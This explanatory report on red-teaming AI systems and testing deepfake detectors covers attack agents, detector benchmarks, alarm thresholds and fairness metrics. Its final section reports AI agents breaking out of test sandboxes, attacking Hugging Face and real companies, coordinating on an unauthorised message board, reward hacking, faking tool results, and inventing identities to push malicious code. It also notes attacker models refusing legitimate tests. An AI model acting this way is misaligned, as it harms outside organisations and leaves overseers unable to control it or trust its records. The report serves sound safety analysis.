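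Of the 674 attacks, 401 fully succeeded, 20 partly succeeded and 253 ended in refusals, so the target complied at least in part in about 62 percent of cases. The headline rate of 85 percent matches the 573 attacks counted as "findings", which include every attack that scored at least 0.3 out of 1. Of these, 152 had low severity. The other 421 match the total number of full and partial successes, which suggests that the headline rate counts 152 refusals as successes.

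For individual attacks, Dheekonda and colleagues report success rates of 100 percent for gradual escalation and 100 and 96 percent for the two rewording searches. These can't average out to 85 percent, let alone 62, if all the rates measure the same thing, so they probably give the share of goals on which an attack succeeded at least once. The breakdown by disguise is more informative. Undisguised requests succeeded 80 percent of the time, so the target had weak defences to begin with. Requests disguised by encoding the text succeeded less often, at 75 percent.

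Using the same model to write the attacks and score the replies adds further uncertainty. The speed result is also narrower than the paper's subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*, suggests. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would take days, and they didn't run the same test with human experts for comparison. The result also provides little evidence about current leading models, as Help Net Security points out in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*.

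Dheekonda and colleagues cite better evidence for automation from a larger exercise, in which 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for manual ones. However, participants chose their own approach, and those who could automate an attack may have been more skilled to begin with. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better than the agent at long chains of reasoning, at new kinds of attack, and at social engineering that depends heavily on context, which is what the bank's impostor does.

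The model that runs the agent also sometimes mistakes a legitimate test for a real attack and refuses to prepare it. Dheekonda said that models with strong safety training do this for sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For this reason, the case study used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge. A possible alternative is to take an ordinary safety-trained model and train it further to attack, as Padmakumar and colleagues did with their generator.

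If the agent refuses to write attacks in some category, the target records no failures there, and a dashboard may show the category as clean. The bank should log every refusal as an untested scenario and give those scenarios to another model or a person.

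## Building a deepfake test for detectors

A written script can test what an impostor says to the bank, but a deepfake test also needs the impostor's face and voice. It needs genuine recordings as well, because a detector has to tell them apart from the fakes. If all the fakes come from one program, or if the testers compress the fakes but not the genuine recordings, a detector can score well without being able to recognise a real impostor.

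The tester first chooses the harms and the media, then picks the generators and holds some of them out. The tester pairs each fake with a genuine counterpart and sends both through the channel that customers use. The tester then sets the alarm threshold before scoring the detector.

### Harms and media

The kind of fake a test needs depends on the harm being tested. An impostor opening an account in a victim's name needs a selfie video and an identity document, while one trying to get a payment released needs a voice or face that stays convincing during a live call. A detector's good result on one is little evidence of how it will do on the other.

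Fakes in the same medium also differ in how much of the recording is false. Some programs replace a face in a real video, some alter the lips to match new words, and some generate the whole scene. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested video detectors on fakes collected from social media. Accuracy was 31 percent lower on videos with only some fake faces, and 17 percent lower on videos altered outside the face. Most detectors are built on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout and that the face is the altered part. Audio detectors did worse on languages other than English and on recordings with background music. If a bank's customers speak several languages and call from noisy places, its test should therefore include those languages and background noise in both genuine and fake calls.

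### Choosing generators and holding some out

A held-out generator is one whose output nobody used to build or tune the detector. Testers need several, because criminals can switch to a new generator as soon as it comes out. *Synthetic Image Detection* describes a 2022 student contest in which the best entries were about 10 percent less accurate on images from unknown generators than on images from known ones. In another contest that year, some teams made deepfakes and others built detectors. Most of the detectors missed fakes more often than they raised false alarms, which *DFGC 2022* (2022) attributes to unfamiliar types of fake.

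The gap is much larger for current video. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine academic detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, on 2,420 fake clips and 271 genuine ones. The fakes were short clips of a person speaking in public, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Two detectors that analyse movement had scored 0.94 and 0.92 on a 2025 set of face swaps and talking faces, but scored 0.50 and 0.63 on the new clips. The best of the nine scored 0.70.

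The generators in that comparison were not only newer but also produced entire scenes, while the detectors had learned to find altered faces. To see how much the old training data mattered, Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one new generator at a time and tested it on different scenes. After training on HunyuanVideo 1.5, it scored at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had seen. On the fourth, Kling 3.0, it stayed at about 0.70. Training on Wan 2.2 instead left the average almost unchanged, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered it.

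Detectors can recognise modern fakes, including some from generators they were not trained on, but nobody can yet predict which ones. A test with only one held-out generator could have shown near-perfect performance or hardly any improvement, depending on which generator the tester picked.

The bank buys its detector, and the supplier may not disclose the training data, so the safest choice is a generator released after the supplier finished the version under test. The bank should include commercial generators as well as free ones. In DF26, both movement-based detectors did much worse on clips from the commercial generators, with the AUC falling from 0.57 to 0.35 for one and from 0.71 to 0.48 for the other. Shykula and colleagues warn against concluding that the type of generator caused the drop. The commercial clips covered only two of the three settings, because the platform's terms restricted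 official statements, and all of them started from a text description, whereas some of the free generators also started from a real image.

To keep developers from training on the test recordings, the organisers of a 2026 contest gave the 337 participants only 24 hours with the unlabelled files, then scored the leading entries on a second, private set (*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*). A bank that wants to reuse its test set should likewise keep it from the detector's supplier.

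### Pairing each fake with genuine material

If the fakes show politicians at podiums and the genuine videos show customers in their kitchens, a detector can separate them by the background. For DF26, a language model wrote a description of each genuine clip from four of its frames, and every generator received that description. Shykula and colleagues cut all the clips to five seconds and gave them the same resolution and file format. They also rejected genuine clips with any text on screen, because a news ticker would have been an easy clue.

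This kind of pairing controls for the content of the recordings but not their history. The genuine clips came from existing public collections, so they may carry traces of older cameras and earlier compression that freshly generated clips lack. Some results suggest that such a difference matters. One detector had an AUC of 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine, which means it rated the genuine clip as the more likely fake in about 86 of 100 random pairs. Guessing would be right in about 50, so the detector was responding to a real difference between the two sets but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. This may have happened because the fakes were too clean or the genuine clips too degraded.

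The bank can do better because it can make its own genuine recordings. Consenting volunteers open test accounts on their own phones, and the testers produce fakes of the same people saying the same words. The specification also calls for genuine applicants with cheap phones, head colds and bad lighting. The fakes must include these conditions too, or the detector could treat a poor picture as a sign that the applicant is genuine.

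### Sending both through the real channel

Phone networks and video-call services compress calls, which can remove the traces a detector relies on. Compression can also leave marks on genuine speech that resemble those of a synthetic voice. Testers therefore have to compress the genuine and synthetic samples in the same way.

ASVspoof 5, an international contest for detectors of fake speech, tested them on compressed recordings on a large scale. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation set with 138,688 genuine and 542,086 fake recordings. Some were left uncompressed, and the rest went through one of eleven kinds of compression, four of which kept only the narrow range of frequencies typical of an ordinary phone line. A later data set, described in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), covers compression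 by neural networks in more depth. It contains 158,713 real and fake recordings, plus 1,110,991 copies made by passing each recording through seven such systems. Testers can compare a detector's scores on the original and compressed versions of the same recording to measure the effect of compression alone.

The damage may fall mainly on honest speakers. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports a detector that recognised the ASVspoof 5 attacks almost perfectly but did badly on the genuine recordings. The paper attributes this to compression, which it says was applied only to the genuine recordings, but Wang and colleagues, who organised the contest, write that they compressed both kinds. Their account is more authoritative, but it leaves the high error on genuine speech unexplained. For the bank, this kind of error would mean turning away customers with poor connections,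 and a single combined score wouldn't reveal it.

### The camera and the data stream

The bank's specification distinguishes a fake shown to the camera from one that replaces the camera's feed. Researchers call the first a presentation attack and the second an injection attack. Speech researchers make the same distinction under other names. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) separates physical access from logical access, and one track of ASVspoof 5 assumes that the synthetic voice enters the phone line without passing through the air.

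The two attacks leave different evidence. A camera pointed at a screen also records the screen's surface and the light in the room, which a liveness detector can look for. An injected video lacks these signs because it never passed through the camera, so the bank must rely on traces of the generator or on a separate check that the data came from a real camera. A detector can therefore work very well against one attack and fail against the other. Both attacks can also be used with identity documents. Korshunov (2025) describes a contest on injected images of documents, in which forgers had either swapped the portrait or altered text such as names and dates.

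Testers run the bank's presentation test in a room with ordinary phones. For the injection test, the bank gives them a direct input to a copy of the system, so that nobody has to break the app's protections. This measures how well the detector recognises injected fakes. The bank's security staff need a separate test to find out whether the real app would have accepted the stream.

### Fixing the threshold

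A detector usually produces a score, and the bank has to decide which scores set off an alarm. Many researchers avoid this decision by reporting the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. They find that threshold using the test recordings' correct labels, which a bank doesn't have for future recordings when it sets its own threshold.

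ASVspoof 5 shows how much this can matter. Wang and colleagues assumed that 5 percent of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine one. The cost of a detector's errors is then

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

where 1.9 comes from (1/10) × (0.95/0.05). They computed it twice, once with the best threshold for each detector, chosen afterwards, and once with a threshold fixed in advance. The fixed threshold was −ln 1.9, or about −0.64, and detectors were to accept anything above it. This works if the scores are log-likelihood ratios, which express how much more probable a recording is if it is genuine than if it is fake.

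In the part of the contest that allowed outside training data, the winning detector had an equal error rate of 2.59 percent and a cost of 0.075 at its best threshold. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, so at the fixed threshold of −0.64 it accepted every fake, and its cost was 1.0. The third-place detector had a slightly higher cost at its best threshold, 0.094, but its cost at the fixed threshold, 0.138, was the lowest of all 34 entries.

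The winning detector could separate real from fake speech very well, but a bank that installed it with the preset threshold wouldn't have stopped any fakes. A simple rescaling of the detector's scores would have fixed this. The contest encouraged teams to submit properly scaled scores but didn't require them to.

The bank should set its threshold using recordings that are not in the test set, at a level that flags no more than 3 in 100 genuine applicants, and keep that threshold fixed throughout the test. If the supplier changes the detector, the old threshold may flag a different share of genuine applicants, so the bank has to set it again before retesting.

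### Speech altered to fool detectors

ASVspoof 5 was also the first contest in its series to include speech deliberately altered to mislead detectors. The organisers divided the speakers into three non-overlapping groups. One set of contributors built voice generators from the first group, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the output. A second set of contributors tuned their own generators against those detectors, then cloned voices from the third group. Some of the clones also went through filters designed either to make detectors less accurate or to make the voice more likely to pass speaker verification.

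The detectors were trained on eight attack methods and faced sixteen others in the final evaluation, although several of these were variations on methods from the development set. Two detectors that had done well in earlier contests had equal error rates (EERs) of 29 and 36 percent. The best new entry that used only the contest's training data had an EER of 8.6 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the best entry that used outside data.

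The results don't isolate the effect of the deliberate alterations, because the speakers, recording conditions and generators were also new. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) later gave some indication by breaking down a single detector's results by attack. The detector's overall equal error rate was 3.60 percent. One of the filtered attacks was among the harder ones, at 4.97 percent. But the hardest, at 7.74 percent, was a ready-made voice-cloning model without any filter, and the easiest, at 0.48 percent, was another ready-made cloning model. For this detector, the choice of generator mattered more than whether its output had been altered.

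The attackers in ASVspoof 5 never saw how the contestants' detectors responded. They practised on substitute detectors and hoped their attacks would also work on the contestants' detectors, so the attacks are a fixed set of scenarios, not an adversary in the sense used here. This setup fits the bank's threat model fairly well, since an outside fraud group would also have to practise on other detectors. A group with a copy of the bank's own detector could probably do more damage.

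### Reporting by generator, channel and group

An overall score can combine excellent and terrible results. One detector in DF26 had an AUC of 0.93 on clips that Wan 2.2 made from text and 0.27 on clips from Veo 3.1. An impostor needs only one generator that the detector handles badly, so the bank should list the misses for each generator and route, and the false alarms for each channel. In the speech breakdown, the channel made less difference than the attack. The equal error rate stayed between 2.88 and 3.49 percent for ten kinds of compression and rose to 4.48 percent for the most severe.

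Testers also need to report results separately for each demographic group. *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (2021) found that false alarms were unevenly distributed by gender and race in detectors with an overall accuracy of up to 90.1 percent. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) reported that the five winning entries in Facebook's deepfake detection contest all had difficulty with people with darker skin. At a bank, a false alarm stops a genuine customer from opening an account, so uneven false alarm rates mean that some groups get worse service.

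A contest at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, aimed to reward detectors that treat groups equally. *The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection* reports that more than 64 teams registered and 11 beat the organisers' baseline. The training data contained over 1.2 million fake faces from 37 generation methods and 400,000 real ones. The organisers reserved a separate collection of deepfakes from real incidents for the test, according to NeurIPS's *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection*. They compared results across six groups defined by gender and skin tone.

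The top two teams labelled every image as fake. *Fairness or folly?* (EIN Presswire, 2026), a press release on the published analysis, reports that they had 50 percent accuracy and a 100 percent false positive rate, but near-perfect fairness scores. Their fairness scores were high because the contest's measures compare results between groups. Demographic parity compares the share of images flagged in each group, which was 100 percent for all of them. Equalized odds compares the rates of correct and false alarms, which were also 100 percent for every group. A third measure compares accuracy, which for a detector that always answers "fake" equals the proportion of fakes in the group, so it is similar across groups if those proportions are similar.

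The contest used a fixed threshold of 0.5, as a careful tester would, but its ranking gave too little weight to whether a detector worked at that threshold. The organisers now want teams to report several combinations of accuracy and fairness instead of a single score. They also credit the top-ranked entry's success to its training data and its combination of two networks. That explanation is hard to accept because the detector gave the same answer to every image, and any detector that did so would have looked equally fair.

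The bank's limit of 3 false alarms per 100 genuine applicants prevents this outcome. Such a detector would have passed NIST's 25 percent limit on differences between groups, because it performed equally badly for all of them. The bank needs both an absolute limit and a comparison between groups.

### From benchmarks to media in circulation

Media made for a test has reliable labels, but it only includes the kinds of fakes the testers thought to make. Chandra and colleagues instead collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, either on social media or by submitting them to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used mainly by journalists. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

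Seven people labelled the dataset by tracing each item to its source and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out items they couldn't classify. The team leader rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6 percent of them for video, 7.9 percent for audio and 9 percent for images. Most of these disagreements were between a definite label and "unknown". Chandra and colleagues concluded that a detector should be able to reach 90 percent accuracy, although two people can agree on a label and both be wrong.

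Detectors with freely available code did very badly. For each medium, the table gives the AUC of the best and worst of three models, on the data their developers originally used and on the new material.

| | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Audio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.58 |
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.56 |

Chandra and colleagues summarise this as an average fall of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. The three video models in their results fell by about 41 percent on average, so the 50 percent figure may include other models. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A detector that falls by 50 percent, from 1.0 to 0.5, can no longer tell real from fake.

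Commercial detectors did better. Of the 22 that Chandra and colleagues tested, in versions from December 2024, the best were 78 percent accurate on video, 89 percent on audio and 82 percent on images. When the best image detector flagged an image as fake, it was almost always right, but it missed 29 percent of the fakes. The audio figure is probably too high. When sources couldn't settle whether a voice was synthetic, the team labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, so those detectors were scored partly against their own results.

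The material was also unusually difficult, because people tend to submit what they can't judge for themselves. A detector would probably do better on the full range of material online. For a bank, the results on these difficult cases may still be more relevant, since a competent impostor will try to make a fake that is at least hard to judge.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, see such results as part of a general problem. The three researchers, from the Vector Institute in Toronto, argue that detectors rest on five assumptions:

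- Fakes have visible flaws, such as seams where a false face meets a real background.
- Generators leave characteristic patterns in an image's frequencies.
- Fake video flickers or drifts from one frame to the next.
- Synthetic faces fail to reproduce biological signals such as blinking or the faint colour changes caused by blood flow.
- Whatever traces exist survive compression and re-recording.

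Newer generators weaken the first four, and ordinary distribution weakens the fifth. Scores on older benchmarks can stay high even so, because their recordings still contain the old traces. An earlier version of the paper called this the "Generalization Illusion", according to Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models*.

The paper makes an argument and reports no new measurements of detectors. Its main claim, that a benchmark score doesn't carry over to new generators and channels, is well supported by Deepfake-Eval-2024 and DF26. It is less clear how permanent the problem is. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the audio detectors on part of their new material, the AUC on the rest rose to between 0.88 and 0.92. Together with the retraining experiment in DF26, this suggests that much of the failure comes from outdated training data, which developers can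 replace. Video detectors improved less evenly, and one still had an AUC of 0.56 after retraining. Developers would also have to retrain detectors again as generators change.

Four commercial speech detectors now have equal error rates between 0.38 and 0.79 percent on the ASVspoof 5 benchmark, compared with 2.59 percent for the winner in 2024. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) cites these figures from an academic leaderboard and claims an even lower error rate for its own product, including on the deliberately altered speech. But the benchmark's attacks date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have had two years to study them, so the better scores could reflect real progress or familiarity with an old test. Telling the two apart would require running the same detectors on new recordings every year.

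### Government and industry tests

The UK government wants to make this kind of testing consistent. In February 2026 it announced a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors against threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, and said it would use the framework to set expectations for industry (*Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*). The week before, it funded a four-day challenge, hosted by Microsoft, in which more than 350 participants had to identify real, fake and partly altered media under time pressure.

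The Home Office is developing the framework with other departments and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. By 19 February the UK government described it as launched, but its *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* explains that the evaluation was still under way and that the new standards would be based on the results. Neither announcement specifies the generators, channels or pass marks, so a bank can't yet use the framework as a model for its own test.

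The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, runs a sandbox in which banks can test AI systems under supervision. HKMA (2025) announced a second round with 27 projects from 20 banks and 14 technology partners. Trials were to begin in early 2026, and HKMA said that several participants would use AI to simulate attacks on their own defences.

Two of the banks have since reported deepfake test results, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*. Ping An Digital Bank tested a system for detecting manipulated or synthetic selfies and reported accuracy above 96 percent. HSBC made about 20 deepfake attempts on its controls and none succeeded, but that is too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

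Biometric Update points out that the systems are hard to compare because little detail about the methods is public. The published account omits which generators made the fakes, whether the detectors had been exposed to their output before, whether the testers showed the fakes to a camera or injected them, and how many genuine customers the systems turned away. HSBC's figure also appears to cover its controls as a whole, while Ping An's covers detection.

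### How many alarms are right

The most important gap is in the word "accuracy", which combines two rates that a bank needs to know separately. Sensitivity is the share of fakes a detector catches, and specificity is the share of genuine applicants it lets through. Accuracy weights these rates by the shares of fake and genuine images in the test set. If only 4 percent of the images are fake, a detector that never raises an alarm is 96 percent accurate.

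Suppose a detector has 96 percent sensitivity and specificity, and the bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 100 are fake. The detector catches 96 of the fakes. It also flags 4 percent of the 99,900 genuine applicants, or 3,996 people. About 2.3 percent of the 4,092 flagged applications are therefore fake, and a reviewer would have to check about 43 of them for every fake found.

Ping An's reported accuracy doesn't give either of these rates. On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images, all three of the following detectors would be 96 percent accurate:

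| Sensitivity | Specificity | Fakes caught, of 100 | Genuine applicants flagged, of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 100% | 92 | 0 | 100% |
| 96% | 96% | 96 | 3,996 | 2.3% |
| 100% | 92% | 100 | 7,992 | 1.2% |

The share also depends on how common fakes are. Ho and colleagues consider a defence that stops 90 percent of attacks and lets 99 percent of legitimate interactions pass. If 1 interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6 percent of its interventions are justified. At 1 in 1,000 the figure is 8.3 percent, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 0.9 percent. The AUC is the same in all three cases. Since a bank rarely knows how many of its applicants are impostors, it should calculate the share for a range of plausible impostor rates.

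The bank's pass mark doesn't solve this problem. A detector that flags 3 percent of genuine applicants would just meet it, but in 100,000 applications with 100 fakes, it would produce 2,997 false alarms. If it caught 96 of the fakes, about 3.1 percent of its alarms would be for actual fakes. Reviewers would need about 515 hours to check all the alarms at ten minutes each. For half of the alarms to be for actual fakes, the detector could flag only about 1 in 1,000 genuine applicants.

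Whether the bank can accept so many false alarms depends on what it does in response to each one. Ho and colleagues suggest that more false alarms may be justified if the response is to call back before a large transfer than if it is to block routine calls. They also warn that a test with deliberately difficult genuine cases can exaggerate the number of false alarms in ordinary use. The bank therefore needs a second set of genuine recordings, drawn at random from its normal applicants, to estimate how many people the detector would flag on an average day.

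## How the generating system can itself cause harm

The adversary in a test may be an agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent can act on anything its connection reaches, whereas a recording in a test set has no effect until someone plays it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations or people. A deepfake test carries a similar risk if an agent places the calls, because a wrong number could connect it to someone outside the test.

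### Why a better attacker is more dangerous

An adversary is most useful when it has the skill and tools of a serious criminal and plenty of time. Testers often switch off its safeguards as well. OpenAI reports in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it ran its cyber tests without the filters that protect its public products, to measure the most its models could do. Each of these choices also increases the damage the adversary can do if it attacks the wrong system. Help Net Security reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that by December 2026, two OpenAI models with disabled safeguards had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the cheaper model.

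The reward adds to the danger because it usually measures only whether the adversary succeeded, not how. None of the three terms in the generators' training objective (score, drift and novelty) penalises an attack for succeeding against the wrong system.

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. OpenAI found examples in the training records of the models behind the incident. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could try out but not read. It found a way to read the library, copied it and received the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time but had no way to set it, so it took administrator control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one training run.

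Unsolvable tasks make cheating more attractive. Suppose success earns one point and the judge deducts one point when it detects a breach of scope. If cheating succeeds 5 percent of the time and is detected 2 percent of the time, it earns 0.03 points on average. An honest attempt may earn far more than that on a solvable task, but it earns nothing on an unsolvable one. With these figures, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 points to make cheating on an unsolvable task score worse than an honest attempt.

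### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and working in groups. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

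Agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained passwords and keys, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also used an account and a rented server belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

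Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alarm about other activity on its network.

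Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service until it failed. OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of the service, took it offline and blocked the weaknesses the company had identified. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the new breakout began a day later.

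OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

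The message board also shows how much the unsolvable tasks mattered. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task came up, on average, about 47 times as often as any other task.

OpenAI and the outside researchers disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the secret code that proves any task in the set is solved. The agents held back from submitting it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As the three researchers understand it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated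 successfully without attacking Hugging Face. If this account is right, keeping the solutions off the internet would probably not have prevented the attack, but removing the unsolvable tasks would have taken away much of the reason for it.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. About 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked tool results, though all of these were apparently small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded false results. Either way, testers can't assume that a capable adversary's transcript is an accurate account of the test.

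The outside investigation is much better evidence about the agents' behaviour than about OpenAI's. The researchers spent six days on site. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed the questions with them, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident. The researchers could not run the main model themselves, and the transcripts were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

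### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, all in tests built by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

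In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It took passwords and keys and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

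PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

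These agents already had an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had to break out of their isolation. The connection was open because two organisations had each misunderstood the setup, and neither had checked it or watched the runs closely enough to notice.

Other developers' models were involved in similar tests. Tom's Guide's *'You cannot govern what you cannot see'* reports that Google's Gemini obtained credentials from the internet and hacked three websites during a test by Irregular. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that some of Irregular's simulated networks were connected to the real internet, and names Meta and OpenAI alongside Anthropic as companies whose models were being tested. These press accounts are weaker evidence than the developers' own incident reports. If they are right, the cases aren't independent evidence about each company's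 models, because one contractor's mistake can affect several companies' tests.

### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI had opened the connection so that its agents could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. It ran a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

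The most serious incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of one of the files opened it in an isolated environment.

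AISI's security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when data left the test system through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being vigilant. Some prompts were misconfigured, which led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The misconfiguration can't fully explain the agent's behaviour, because it also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed.

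In September, OpenAI disclosed six further instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. It also repeats a claim that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. Neither company has confirmed that figure in its incident reports, so it can't be used to estimate how often breaches occur.

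### How often it happens

Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs work out to about 1 in 47,000. AISI's figure, 10 in 122 or about 8 percent, counts runs rather than incidents, so the comparable Anthropic figure is 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Both Anthropic figures exclude the fourth incident because it came from a different batch of transcripts.

| | Anthropic, July review | AISI, July evaluation |
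|---|---|---|
| Runs | 141,006 | 122 |
| Internet access | Thought possible; open by mistake in the harmful runs | Open on purpose |
| What counts as a case | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, successful or not |
| Runs affected | 6, in 3 incidents | 10, with 19 actions |
| Share of runs | About 1 in 23,500 | About 1 in 12 |

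The shares still differ by a factor of about 1,900, but AISI's agents weren't necessarily 1,900 times as dangerous. Anthropic's total covers runs from many evaluations, and it isn't clear in how many of them the model had a working connection. If some runs had no connection, the rate among those that did must have been higher. AISI's figure also includes failed attempts, which Anthropic's criterion leaves out.

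The overall rate also depends on which models were used. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected (21 percent), compared with 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 with the other five models. Even the 21 percent is uncertain, because the affected runs were connected. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the ten affected runs provide much less evidence about the underlying rate than ten independent ones would.

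A rare event can still be likely to occur in a large campaign. If incidents occurred independently at Anthropic's rate of 1 in 47,000 runs, a tester with 100 runs would have a 0.2 percent chance of at least one incident. The chance would rise to 19 percent with 10,000 runs and 88 percent with 100,000. Automation makes campaigns of that size easy to run, so a developer can expect an event that a small team would probably never see.

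Multiplying the rate of breaches per run by the number of runs understates the danger if agents can communicate, because a single breach can then spread to hundreds of runs. At OpenAI, one agent set up the main message board, and others found it. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours, and Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of them joined the attack.

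### A failure of alignment or of security?

People disagree about whether to blame the models or the test environments. Alignment concerns whether a model reliably pursues what its developers intend, while ordinary security concerns whether the surrounding controls hold whatever the model does.

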